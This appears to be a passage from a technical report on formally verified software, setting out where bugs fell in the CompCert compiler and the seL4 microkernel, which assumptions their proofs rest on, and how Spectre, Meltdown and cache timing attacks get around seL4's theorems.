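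According to CompCert's project page, the present register allocator dates from version 2.0, in 2013, and verified code checks each allocation it produces. A mistake in the allocator can therefore stop a compilation but should not corrupt the output. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) lists a failure that stopped compilation at about this stage, on ARM functions with many floating-point arguments.

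### From modelled assembly to machine code

CompCert's proof covers compilation down to a data structure that lists assembly instructions. Some of these are pseudo-instructions, such as those that set up a stack frame, copy a block of memory or jump through a table. Unverified OCaml code expands each one into several real instructions. This step is unproved partly because of CompCert's memory model, in which every variable has its own separate block and a pointer is a block plus an offset. A real processor has a single range of addresses and sets up a stack frame by subtracting from the stack pointer. The model has no simple way to express that this subtraction creates a new block.

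CompCert expands its pseudo-instruction for copying memory in many different ways, depending on the size of the block, its alignment and which registers hold the addresses. An incorrect test for whether two registers were the same caused CompCert to produce wrong code for ARM, AArch64 (64-bit ARM), PowerPC and RISC-V. The code compiled, assembled and linked without error. This is probably the most serious bug in the audit, since CompCert uses this pseudo-instruction whenever a program copies a structure.

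Expansions also need registers for temporary values. The Coq specification lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction may overwrite, and the OCaml expansion code, in a different file, has to match that list. CompCert's developers have corrected errors in the lists for AArch64, ARM and RISC-V. None of these errors seems to have produced wrong code, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the registers missing from the lists.

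Some of CompCert's pseudo-instructions overwrote the return-address register without listing it among the registers they change. A function that calls no other function does not need to save its return address, so some compilers skip that step. If someone had added this optimization to CompCert for AArch64 or RISC-V, all the proofs would still have gone through, but functions using those pseudo-instructions would have returned to the wrong place.

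The next unverified step prints each instruction as text for the assembler. One bug put the arguments in the wrong order for some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a×b+c in one step. Swapping b and c, for example, turns 2×3+4 = 10 into 2×4+3 = 11. The bug went unnoticed because CompCert uses these instructions only when the programmer explicitly requests them in the source code. In CompCert-KVX, another bug printed "nand" as "and", which inverts every bit of the result. An ordinary assembler and linker, usually from GCC or LLVM, then produce the executable and could also introduce errors.

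The model of the processor can also be wrong. Kalray's processor has a load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. CompCert-KVX's model followed the manual, but it treated an address just past the end of a variable as invalid and predicted 0. The processor checks only whole pages of memory, so it would return whatever was stored there. The developers changed the prediction to "undefined", which allows any value.

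CompCert's theorem covers programs compiled entirely by CompCert, including, since version 2.7 in 2016, those compiled one file at a time. Most programs also use libraries built by another compiler, and the two compilers must follow the same calling conventions. When a function receives a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register, the upper half may contain zeros, copies of the sign bit or leftover data, depending on the platform. If CompCert expects zeros and the other compiler leaves something else, the function may use the wrong number. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that nobody formally verifies that CompCert's code is consistent about this.

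The audit also found that CompCert's model unrealistically assumes that `malloc`, the function that requests memory, always succeeds. It actually returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and careful programmers check for this. An optimization proved correct in this model could delete the check as unnecessary, although none is known to do so.

### Where the bugs were

All the bugs in the audit were outside the proved parts of CompCert. Two were in elaboration, a few were in the processor models, and most were in the expansion and printing of instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute them to ordinary causes: printing code is tedious to write, expansions have many cases, and two files have to be kept consistent. They found no bugs caused by axioms or extraction, although academic researchers have put much effort into removing both from the trusted computing base. They think checking the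 assembly model and calling conventions against real platforms would do more for reliability.

Older release notes also record problems in the front end. AbsInt (2015) listed problems with wide string literals and array initializers, and AbsInt's *CompCert v2.6* corrected the initial values of arrays of wide characters.

The audit discusses versions up to 3.10, so later bugs can test its ranking. The table classifies fixes from six later releases. Its sources are the 3.11 notes, AbsInt's *CompCert 3.13*, *CompCert 3.16* and 3.17 notes, and NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, for *Release 3.12* (2022) and the 3.14 notes. The notes rarely name the faulty part, so the last column relies partly on the audit's account of what each stage does.

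| Version | Fault | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11 | RISC-V: conversion between 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers when the input is "not a number" | Processor model |
| 3.11 | RISC-V: calls to distant functions at the end of a function failed to link | Expansion and printing |
| 3.12 | Nested conditions became badly typed intermediate code, which the compiler then rejected | Proved translation |
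| 3.13 | Functions with a variable number of arguments could lose track of those arguments | Probably the model |
| 3.13 | Whether a bit-field was signed depended on how the program named its type | Front end |
| 3.13 | The type for wide characters broke the rules of two platforms | Calling conventions |
| 3.14 | Windows on x86: wrong instruction for setting up a stack frame | Expansion and printing |
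| 3.14 | ARM: error in printing register s17 | Expansion and printing |
| 3.14 | ARM: floating-point constants too far from the code that loads them | Expansion and printing |
| 3.16 | Some initializers for unions with unnamed members | Front end |
| 3.17 | Minor errors in evaluating constants during compilation | Front end |

Seven of the eleven faults are in the front end or in the expansion and printing of instructions, as the audit would suggest. Not all of them could silently produce wrong code. A link error, for example, leaves the user with no program to run. The fault in the proved translation does not contradict CompCert's theorem, which allows the compiler to stop with an error.

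The variable-argument fault comes closest to the proved code. A function such as `printf` finds its arguments through a record called a va_list. When a function ends by calling another, CompCert can free the first function's stack frame before the call. The second function may then use a va_list that points to the freed memory. CompCert's proof covers this optimization, so the most likely explanation is that the model did not connect the va_list to the stack frame. The developers turned the optimization off for variable-argument functions.

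CompCert's record has been good enough for use in aircraft. According to its project page, CompCert was qualified in March 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, the first time using a compiler had earned credit towards certifying critical avionics software.

### Which trusted parts random programs can reach

A random C program goes through every stage from the preprocessor to the linker, so a mistake at any stage can change its output. One such program exposed the "nand" bug. In a reply to Regehr's post about his tests, Leroy listed checking the formal semantics of C as one use of the program generator Csmith. CompCert-KVX's developers regularly run programs from Csmith and another generator, YARPGen, and compare the results with GCC's.

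Csmith could not have found the fused multiply-add bug in 2011, because the programs it generated then had no floating-point arithmetic. Another bug in CompCert-KVX affected only functions with a very large stack frame or many parameters. No C program could reveal the wrong lists of overwritten registers, because the code that CompCert produced was correct. Nor could a C program reveal the assumption that `malloc` always succeeds, as long as no optimization relies on that assumption.

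Csmith does little to test calling conventions because one compiler normally builds the whole test program, so only calls to the C library reach code built by a different compiler. Compiling half of each program with CompCert and half with GCC would test them much more thoroughly.

Someone reading hundreds of print statements can easily overlook two swapped arguments, which a test that runs each instruction would catch. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic tests of this kind for the printing and expansion code. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, Gourdin and colleagues, 2023) later described their own mixture of tests and proofs, and concluded that even verified software may need extensive testing.

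### Moving trusted parts inside the proof

CompCert's developers have gradually proved more of the compiler. Version 2.3, released in 2014, added a proof of the parser. Monniaux and Boulmé proposed replacing each general pseudo-instruction with several narrow ones, each with a fixed expansion, and using proved code to select among them.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a similar change to memory copying. Berard and Kreckel work at Framatome, which uses CompCert to compile software for nuclear reactor protection. Engineers there draw diagrams, which a program translates into C code full of structure copies. CompCert compiled these copies into slow code, and Berard and Kreckel did not want to add complicated optimizations to a step that had no proof.

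They instead changed Chamois-CompCert, a variant of the compiler, so that proved code splits each copy into pieces small enough for a single load and store. For example, a nine-byte block that starts at a multiple of four becomes two four-byte pieces and a one-byte piece. The proof also covers the loops that copy large blocks. Only a simple one-to-one translation of each piece must still be trusted without proof, because of how CompCert's memory model represents fragments of pointers. The compiler changes, which also merge neighbouring copies, made the functions that route input signals run 1.64 times as fast on average on Framatome's hardware. The company has not yet added them to its own tools.

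Other projects address the start and end of compilation. Vélus translates Lustre, a language for control systems, directly into one of CompCert's intermediate languages, so it doesn't need the C front end. AbsInt's Valex tool compares the finished executable with CompCert's internal assembly code, which can reveal assembler or linker errors. CompCertELF adds a verified assembler for x86 and a verified linker for part of ELF, a common file format for executables.

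Slides from LIP6 list CakeML as a self-compiling ("bootstrapped") ML compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL. Its proof covers the compiler's own machine code. The developers defined the compiler as functions in HOL's logic, and a tool translated these into CakeML source code with a proof that the two match. The developers then ran the compiler on that source inside HOL, which produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code is correct. Users therefore do not have to trust an extractor, an OCaml compiler or a separate assembler for the compiler's code. They still have to trust HOL's checker, the models of the language and processor, and the code that connects a program to the operating system.

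Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly is always safer than going through OCaml. Many people use OCaml's compiler, so someone is likely to find its bugs, while a specialized code generator may serve only a few projects. A specialized generator also depends on models of instructions and calling conventions, which are hard to get right without extensive testing. CakeML had problems of this kind on the MIPS-64 processor, involving limits on the size of numbers inside instructions, much like CompCert's early PowerPC bugs.

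None of the CompCert bugs in the audit came from extraction or the OCaml compiler, both of which CakeML's approach avoids. But a proof down to machine code also covers the expansion and encoding of instructions, where most of CompCert's bugs were.

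## The seL4 kernel: its stated assumptions and its bug record

Most of CompCert's bugs were in the steps closest to the processor. An operating-system kernel deals with the processor far more than a compiler does, because it saves and restores registers, flushes caches and sets up the machine at startup. seL4's developers left these jobs out of their proof and proved almost everything else. They also publish a list of their assumptions, so anyone can compare the kernel's bugs with it.

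seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the most basic jobs itself and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. A program can act on a page of memory, a thread or any other kernel object only if it holds a capability for it, a kind of token that the program cannot forge. Whoever sets up the system decides which program gets which capabilities.

### From security properties to machine code

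seL4's proofs connect five descriptions of the kernel, here in order from the most abstract to the most concrete:

1. Security properties, such as integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program learns data without permission).
2. An abstract specification of what each system call does, 4,900 lines long.
3. An executable specification of how the kernel does it, 13,000 lines long, which a tool generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
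4. The C code, 8,700 lines long.
5. The binary, which is the machine code that the processor runs.

The theorem that Klein and colleagues completed in 2009 covers the middle three. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the abstract specification allows everything the C code does. The two specifications can look very different. For example, the kernel records which capability came from which. This record is a tree in the abstract specification and a doubly linked list in the executable one, so the proof has to show that the list always represents the tree.

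About 80% of the work on the first refinement went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every system call. Some of them justify a shortcut the kernel takes before it reuses a block of memory. Nothing may still refer to an object inside the block, but searching the whole memory would be slow, so the kernel only checks whether the block's capability has any descendants in the capability tree, which takes a simple pointer comparison. One invariant is that every object in use has at least one capability. Another is that any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own. Together they imply that a block whose capability has no descendants contains no object in use. The check also relies on a third invariant, that references between objects run in both directions, to rule out stray pointers from elsewhere.

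The security proofs came later. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that proving integrity took 7.4 person-months. It took so little effort because refinement preserves integrity, so the team could prove the property for the short abstract specification and use the 2009 theorem to extend it to the C code.

Refinement does not necessarily preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows a function to return either 0 or 1. Code that returns a secret bit meets this specification but reveals the secret. seL4's specification left choices of this kind open, including which thread runs next. The team had to remove every choice whose result a program could observe and then repair the older proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. It also changed the scheduler, whose decisions could carry information from one part of the system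 to another. The confidentiality proof took another 20.4 person-months.

That proof uncovered many ways to pass information through the kernel, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One involved deleting objects, and another involved delivering interrupts. The team changed little in the kernel apart from the scheduler. Instead, the theorem assumes that the system is configured to block these channels. According to seL4's page on its proofs, the confidentiality guarantee applies between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads, and does not cover timing channels.

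The last link connects the C code to the binary. In 2009 the team had trusted the compiler, GCC. Now a tool checks GCC's output one function at a time:

1. It translates the function's machine code into logic, using a model of Arm's instructions developed at the University of Cambridge.
2. It turns both this translation and the C version of the function into flow graphs in a common language.
3. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, try to prove that the graphs behave alike. For loops, the tool first looks for points at which it can line the two versions up.

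By 2014, when GCC 4.5.1 compiled the kernel at a low level of optimization, a tool could prove that the binary matched the C code for all the C functions in the original proof, except those that deal directly with the hardware. At the usual, higher level, it could do so for 214 of 266 functions. The lower level typically made the kernel 15–25% slower. The team found no real compiler errors this way, only small differences between how it and GCC interpreted C. Users of a kernel with this proof no longer have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust the tool and its solvers, which give less assurance than Isabelle.

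According to the blog microkerneldude, people wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines in the 2009 proof, and tools generated the rest. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The security proofs had added about four person-years to the original 20, and the binary proof had added about two.

Changing the kernel can also require a lot of new proof work. The team once added a new kind of capability that the kernel creates when one program calls another and deletes after a single use. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke some of the strict conditions for creating and deleting capabilities that the proofs relied on. Proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The work needed for such changes helps to explain why many of seL4's features have no proof.

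### Which configurations have which proofs

seL4 runs on many processors, with many optional features, and each proof covers only particular combinations. The table follows the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, with two more recent results from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The foundation is a membership organisation of companies and universities that develop or use the kernel.

| Configuration | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches the C code |
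|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with floating point (i.MX 8M Mini) | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes (completed in 2026) | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes (completed in 2026) | Not listed | Not listed |
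| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

In hypervisor mode, seL4 can run whole operating systems as virtual machines. The real-time version controls how much processor time each task gets, so that urgent and less urgent tasks can share a processor. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, lists a proof of correct compilation for 64-bit RISC-V, but the foundation's list gives a binary proof only for the i.MX 6.

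Only one row in the table has every proof. For most of the others, a compiler error could still put a flaw into the running kernel. None of the proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores or using Intel's virtualization extensions. A laptop or server that uses either feature runs a kernel that shares much of its code with the verified one, but no proof covers that kernel as a whole.

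Since the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), every Arm platform that seL4 supports has had a verified configuration, though users still have to choose it.

### The assumptions one by one

Klein and colleagues assumed in 2009 that the compiler was correct. Later work has removed that assumption, but only where the binary proof applies. The other assumptions they listed are still on seL4's list.

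The Arm kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code. Most of it runs when the processor enters or leaves the kernel, saving one program's registers and loading another's. If it misses a register, a program may read what another program left there, or find its own value overwritten. The binary proof does not cover code that uses some special hardware instructions, because the Cambridge model leaves them out. The developers rely on careful manual review and testing instead. Other groups have verified assembly code and context switches in their own systems, but seL4's developers still describe combining all these methods in one framework as a serious scientific challenge.

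The main proof assumes that the boot code, which is about 1,200 lines long, leaves the kernel's data in a consistent state. The proof works by induction, showing that if the data are consistent before a system call, they are consistent after it. If the boot code placed two kernel objects in overlapping memory, the invariants would be false from the start, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about any later system call. The team once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code, but no current configuration includes that proof. On the i.MX 6, there is a proof about the next stage of startup, in which an ordinary program creates the other programs and gives them their capabilities.

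The proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the model predicts. Processor manuals often list many known faults, which the developers must take into account. Klein and colleagues met a simple case on a development board that kept delivering interrupts the kernel had switched off. Their model ruled this out, so the code for handling such interrupts looked useless, and a programmer who trusted the model might have deleted it. They point out that the model could be changed to include the fault. Such changes cover only faults that somebody has noticed. Testing on real boards finds some of the others, but no proof about software can remove the assumption entirely.

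Caches and address translation cause subtler problems. A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables that the kernel controls. To save time, the processor keeps recent translations in a small memory called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. If the kernel takes a page away from program A and gives it to program B but forgets to clear the old translation, A can still read and write a page that now belongs to B. seL4's model has no TLB or caches, so the proof would succeed even if the line of code that clears the translation were missing. Klein and colleagues modelled the functions that manage the TLB and caches as having no effect on the memory that the C code uses, and warned that this is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. The developers test these functions more heavily than most of the kernel.

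The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation, so the kernel keeps a fixed window onto physical memory in every program's address space to ensure that its addresses always work. The team proved that this window is always there, along with other conditions that should make the simple model of memory valid. But Isabelle did not check that the team had found every necessary condition. The developers say that users have to trust them on this point and that human error is possible. Later research showed how to model the translation of kernel addresses from first principles, but the assumption remains.

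Devices such as network cards can often write to memory without going through the processor, using direct memory access (DMA). These writes bypass the page tables, so a faulty or malicious driver could tell a network card to store the next packet on top of the kernel, and the theorems about the kernel's data would no longer apply. The proof therefore assumes that there are no such devices or that they do not misbehave, which in practice means verifying their drivers as well. Many processors have a unit, called a System MMU on Arm, that checks the addresses devices use. An older version of the list of assumptions, from Trustworthy Systems, described work to remove this assumption by using that unit. No verified configuration covers the System MMU yet.

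The developers also assume that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. They consider a checking error much less likely than a failure of one of the hardware-related assumptions, and the kernel's bug record so far supports this view.

### Bugs found before and during the proofs

Students using the kernel in several projects and other developers porting it to x86 processors had found 16 defects by the time the team began to verify the C code. The C proof then uncovered 144 more, bringing the total to about 18 defects per thousand lines of C. The code had taken two person-months to write.

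The comparison makes testing look worse than it is, because nobody had set out to test the kernel thoroughly. The kinds of bugs are more informative than the ratio. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places a programmer had forgotten to update after a change. On Arm, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for this value, but one place checked for zero. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

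The team had already fixed deeper faults in the design during the earlier proof, between the two specifications. That proof led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half of them to correct errors. Typical errors were missing checks on what a program passed to the kernel and side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. If the team had proved only that the C code matched the executable specification, the kernel would have contained the same errors.

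Later proofs exposed bugs in newer code. The team found a few defects in rare cases when it verified seL4's "fastpath", a hand-optimized route for the most common kind of message between programs. The checks added to fix them raised the time for a message from 224 to 259 processor cycles, though further work brought it down to 227. In 2026 the proofs for the real-time version exposed more faults, which the developers corrected in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

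### Bugs found since 2009

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. They add that small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

The table lists all seven faults that the developers marked as security-relevant in four releases, from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) to version 16.0.0. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists none. The release notes give details of the faults.

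| Fixed in | Fault | First affected version | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Crash when delivering an interrupt to an unattached virtual processor, on multicore Arm | 12.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 | Crash during cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | 5.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory still showed its old contents to programs that bypassed the cache, on some Arm platforms | 4.0.0 | Cache handling |
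| 14.0.0 | Crash after creating several virtual processors from one block of memory, on x86 | 4.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | Crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | All earlier versions | Cache handling, including verified configurations |
| 16.0.0 | Escape from a virtual machine on 64-bit x86 | 13.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | One thread could overwrite another's PAR_EL1 register, on Arm in hypervisor mode | All earlier versions on 32-bit Arm, 9.0.0 on 64-bit | Context switch, including verified configurations |

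The virtual machine escape was the worst of these bugs. An attacker who controlled the operating system inside a virtual machine, with help from the program that managed the machine, could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice and run their own code with full privileges, which gave them control of the whole computer. The fault was in the Intel-specific code that no proof covers.

The cache crash on 32-bit Arm also affected verified configurations, whose theorem implies that the kernel never crashes. A program could map a page of memory and then remove the page table that contained the mapping, which left its capability for the page out of date. If the program then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the kernel used an address that was no longer mapped, and the processor raised a fault that stopped the kernel. In the model, cache maintenance has no effect on the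 kernel, so the proof could not expose the missing check. The corrected kernel first checks whether the page is still mapped.

A similar crash on 64-bit Arm, involving pages the program could not write to, had come to light two years earlier. The developers noted then that 32-bit Arm was not affected. The fault behind the later crash had been in every release up to then. seL4 became open source in July 2014, so the fault remained in public code for about 12 years, in an area where the developers relied on review and tests. PAR_EL1, a register connected with address translation, falls under the assembly-level assumption. The effect was limited to code running at the privilege level of an operating system inside a virtual machine.

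The capability system reduced the damage some of these faults could do. To trigger the 32-bit crash, a program needs capabilities that let it map and unmap page tables. Microkit and CAmkES, the two main frameworks for building static systems on seL4, do not give these capabilities to their components. The same is generally true of the x86 crash that version 14.0.0 fixed. A system in which programs create others as it runs is more exposed, because some of its components need such capabilities.

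The release notes also list faults in the remaining places where a flaw can occur. One was in the tools: GCC 14.2 miscompiled the call that a program on RISC-V uses to give up its turn on the processor. On x86, version 16.0.0 corrected how the kernel reads tables that the firmware passes to it at boot.

One bug on 64-bit Arm allowed the kernel to undo a program's changes to the timer of a virtual processor. Ryan Barry discovered it while working on the integrity proof, and Alison Felizzi found it independently. The functional correctness proof for that configuration was already complete or well advanced but had not exposed the bug, probably because the specification, or the hardware model beneath it, described the same wrong behaviour as the code. If so, work on proving a different property served as a check on the specification.

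None of the faults in the table was a case of proved C code violating its specification. This is mainly evidence that the proof checker and the model of C work, and weaker evidence of how often a machine running seL4 will fail. For the user, a crash during cache maintenance was the same problem as any other kernel crash, although the developers can correctly count it as a failed assumption.

### How complete the public record is

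seL4's code and proofs are public, and a real violation of the specification in the proved code would be a notable discovery. This makes it unlikely that many people know of one and have kept quiet. The record for the unproved parts is weaker. The project adopted a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities only with version 13.0.0, in 2024. Companies that ship modified kernels may find faults without reporting them, and nobody may have looked closely at rarely used configurations.

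The developers also decide which faults count as security-relevant. In version 14.0.0, they listed two faults among the ordinary changes: a use-after-free on x86, in which the kernel goes on using memory it has already released, and a fault on Arm that could give programs access to the floating-point unit even when the settings disallowed it. A count of only the entries under the security heading would miss both.

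The number of known faults depends heavily on how hard people look, so a rise in reports after an audit is better evidence of closer inspection than of a worse kernel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported two possible problems with TLB code, which the developers tidied up in version 13.0.0. In one, the kernel used instructions meant for one Arm processor on another, which apparently ignored them. A company building a cloud platform on seL4 found the x86 crash fixed in 14.0.0. For version 17.0.0, the seL4 Foundation audited the parts of the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. It credits Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, with reporting a number of the issues fixed in that release, and it recommends upgrading because some of the changes affect security.

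### The HACMS exercises

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, with seL4 on its mission computer. DARPA gave a team of professional attackers control of a Linux virtual machine on that computer, whereas a real attacker would first have had to break into Linux. The team tried to get out of the virtual machine and interfere with the rest of the system, but failed.

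This is good evidence that seL4's isolation can work in a complete vehicle with real drivers and a purpose-built configuration. Confining the attackers also depended on that configuration. If the engineers had given the virtual machine a capability for the flight software's memory, the kernel would have let the attackers use it, as the specification requires.

The exercise does not prove that escape was impossible, because the attackers had limited time and tested one system on one kind of hardware. The 32-bit Arm kernels of those years already had the PAR_EL1 fault in hypervisor mode, and it remained there until 2026. The fault would not have let the attackers take control of the helicopter, but it was a gap in the isolation between threads that neither the proof nor the attack revealed.

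## Speculative-execution and timing attacks beneath a verified kernel

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that work even if the kernel contains no mistakes. seL4 was vulnerable to both. The attacks exploit techniques that processors use to run faster, and they let a program read data it has no permission to read. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, a post from soon after the disclosure, they affected almost all x86 processors made in the previous two decades, and Spectre also affected several Arm models.

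### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor hundreds of cycles, so processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. If a branch depends on a value that has not arrived yet, the processor predicts which way the branch will go, based on earlier runs, and executes the instructions on that path without waiting. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the registers and memory look as if those instructions had never run, but the data they fetched stay in the cache.

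Suppose a program checks each index it receives against the length of an array before using it. An attacker can exploit the check in four steps:

1. A wrong guess. After many valid requests, the attacker asks for element 1,000 of a much shorter array. The length has not arrived from memory, so the processor guesses that the index is valid, as it always has been.
2. A memory access that depends on a secret. The processor reads whatever lies at that position, say a byte of a password with the value 83. The program's next instruction uses this value to look up entry 83 of a second table.
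3. A trace in the cache. The length arrives, and the processor discards both results. Entry 83 stays in the cache.
4. A time measurement. The attacker times a read of each entry in the table. Entry 83 comes back faster than the others, which reveals the byte.

The attacker does not need access to the victim's table. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) describes a method called prime-and-probe, in which a spy program fills the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to reread that data. A slow read means the victim's data pushed that piece out, and the piece's position in the cache reveals part of the address the victim used.

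Prime-and-probe is older than Spectre and works without speculation on any program whose memory accesses depend on a secret. Speculation makes the problem worse because it can make a program read secrets that it would never read if its code ran correctly.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Arm's *Cache Speculation Side-channels* (2018) lists three variants:

- Variant 1, a form of Spectre, gets past a check in the victim's software, as in the array example.
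- Variant 2, also Spectre, trains the processor's branch predictor so that the victim speculatively jumps to a piece of code that suits the attacker.
- Variant 3 is Meltdown. The attacker's own program tries to read forbidden memory, and the processor uses the value speculatively before it enforces the ban.

In both forms of Spectre, the victim's code reads a secret it has permission to read, whereas in Meltdown the attacker's code reads the secret without permission. A manufacturer can prevent Meltdown in new processors by never passing on a forbidden value. Spectre is harder to prevent because guessing makes these processors fast. Arm expected the work on variant 1 to continue indefinitely, since programmers have to find each vulnerable place in their code.

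### Why seL4's theorems remained true

seL4's confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the system that differ only in a secret the spy must not learn. In simplified form, it is:

$$\sigma_1 \sim \sigma_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_1' \sim \sigma_2'$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the states of the two runs, σ₁′ and σ₂′ are the states one step later, and ~ means that the spy cannot tell two states apart. Each state contains the registers, the memory and the kernel's data.

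A real processor also has caches and branch predictors, whose contents can be written as μ. The time that the spy's next instruction takes depends on both parts:

$$t = T(\sigma, \mu)$$

The theorem shows that the two runs look the same to the spy in the modelled state σ. It does not cover the microarchitectural state μ, so μ₁ and μ₂ can differ according to the secret, and the running times t₁ and t₂ can then differ too. A spy with a clock can measure this difference without contradicting the proof, because the model does not include time.

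Even under Meltdown, the hardware behaves as the model predicts for everything in the model. The attack looks more like a contradiction because a program learns the contents of memory that is inaccessible to it in the model. But the forbidden read still ends in an error, and the value never reaches a register that the program can inspect.

seL4's list of assumptions deals with this case openly. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant way for information to travel, and the developers add that they know it does not. Functional correctness and integrity do not depend on this assumption. Of the six places where a flaw can sit, this one was in the model of the hardware, and the developers had excluded timing channels from the theorem years before Spectre.

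Trustworthy Systems warned that an attacker who breaks confidentiality may go on to break integrity. For example, an attacker who steals an administrator's password can use it to change data, and the kernel will permit the change.

### What seL4's developers changed

seL4 mapped physical memory into every program's address space, and Meltdown threatened everything in that mapping. Version 9.0.0 added a defence for 64-bit x86 (seL4, 2018). While an ordinary program runs, its address space now contains only the small part of the kernel needed to enter and leave it. Users can turn the defence off on processors that do not need it. Trustworthy Systems expected the change to slow seL4 more than larger kernels, because a microkernel switches between address spaces more often.

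The same version protects the kernel from Spectre on x86 by default, but it does not stop programs from attacking each other. Two optional settings help prevent those attacks by clearing parts of the branch predictor whenever the kernel switches between programs, but they are off by default because they slow the system down. Neither helps with variant 1, so Trustworthy Systems told developers to add speculation barriers to their own code.

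Trustworthy Systems had said it was adding instructions to clear the branch predictor on two older generations of Arm processors. The notes for version 9.0.0 list no such change.

Variant 2 exploits jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs, which in C often come from function pointers. The seL4 team had avoided function pointers in the kernel to make the C code easier to reason about for verification. Trustworthy Systems thought this might also protect the kernel from variant 2, but was still investigating.

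The existing theorems cannot show whether any of these defences works. For example, they are proved in a model that has no branch predictor, so clearing the predictor does not change how the kernel behaves in that model.

### Measuring the leaks

Defences like these address attacks one at a time. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the shared state that the attacks depend on. They define time protection as operating-system mechanisms that stop one security domain (a group of programs that may share information) from affecting the speed of another. They built it into an experimental version of seL4.

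Every shared part of the processor needs one of two treatments. The kernel can partition it, so that each domain has its own share, or flush it, which means resetting it whenever another domain takes over. Large caches can be partitioned because a page's physical address determines which section of the cache it can occupy. This section is the page's "colour". The number of colours is:

$$\frac{S}{wP}$$

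A cache has S/(wP) colours, where S is the cache size, P is the page size, and w is the number of places in the cache where any one address can go. A 256-kilobyte cache with w = 8 and 4-kilobyte pages has 256/(8×4) = 8 colours, so the kernel can give four to each of two domains. A 32-kilobyte cache with the same w and page size has only one colour, which the kernel cannot divide, so it has to flush the cache.

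Flushing a cache can itself leak information, because the processor must first write any changed data back to memory, which takes longer if a domain has changed a lot of it. The kernel therefore starts the next domain only at a fixed time. Ge and colleagues also gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code leaves traces in the cache too, and blocked each domain's interrupts while another was running.

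They tested the defence with a program that deliberately signalled to a spy program in another domain. For each part of the processor, they estimated how many bits the spy could learn from each signal. Random noise can make a closed channel look slightly open, so they shuffled the measurements to break any link with the signals and calculated how much leakage could appear from noise alone.

The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit, with the noise limit in brackets, for programs taking turns on one processor core. The branch target buffer and branch history buffer are parts of the branch predictor, and L1 and L2 are the two levels of cache closest to the core.

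| Shared part | x86, no defence | x86, defended | Arm, no defence | Arm, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
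| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | Not listed | Not listed |

With the defence, only the x86 L2 channel remained clearly open. The x86 instruction cache reading was above its noise limit, but both figures were too small for the measuring tool to resolve.

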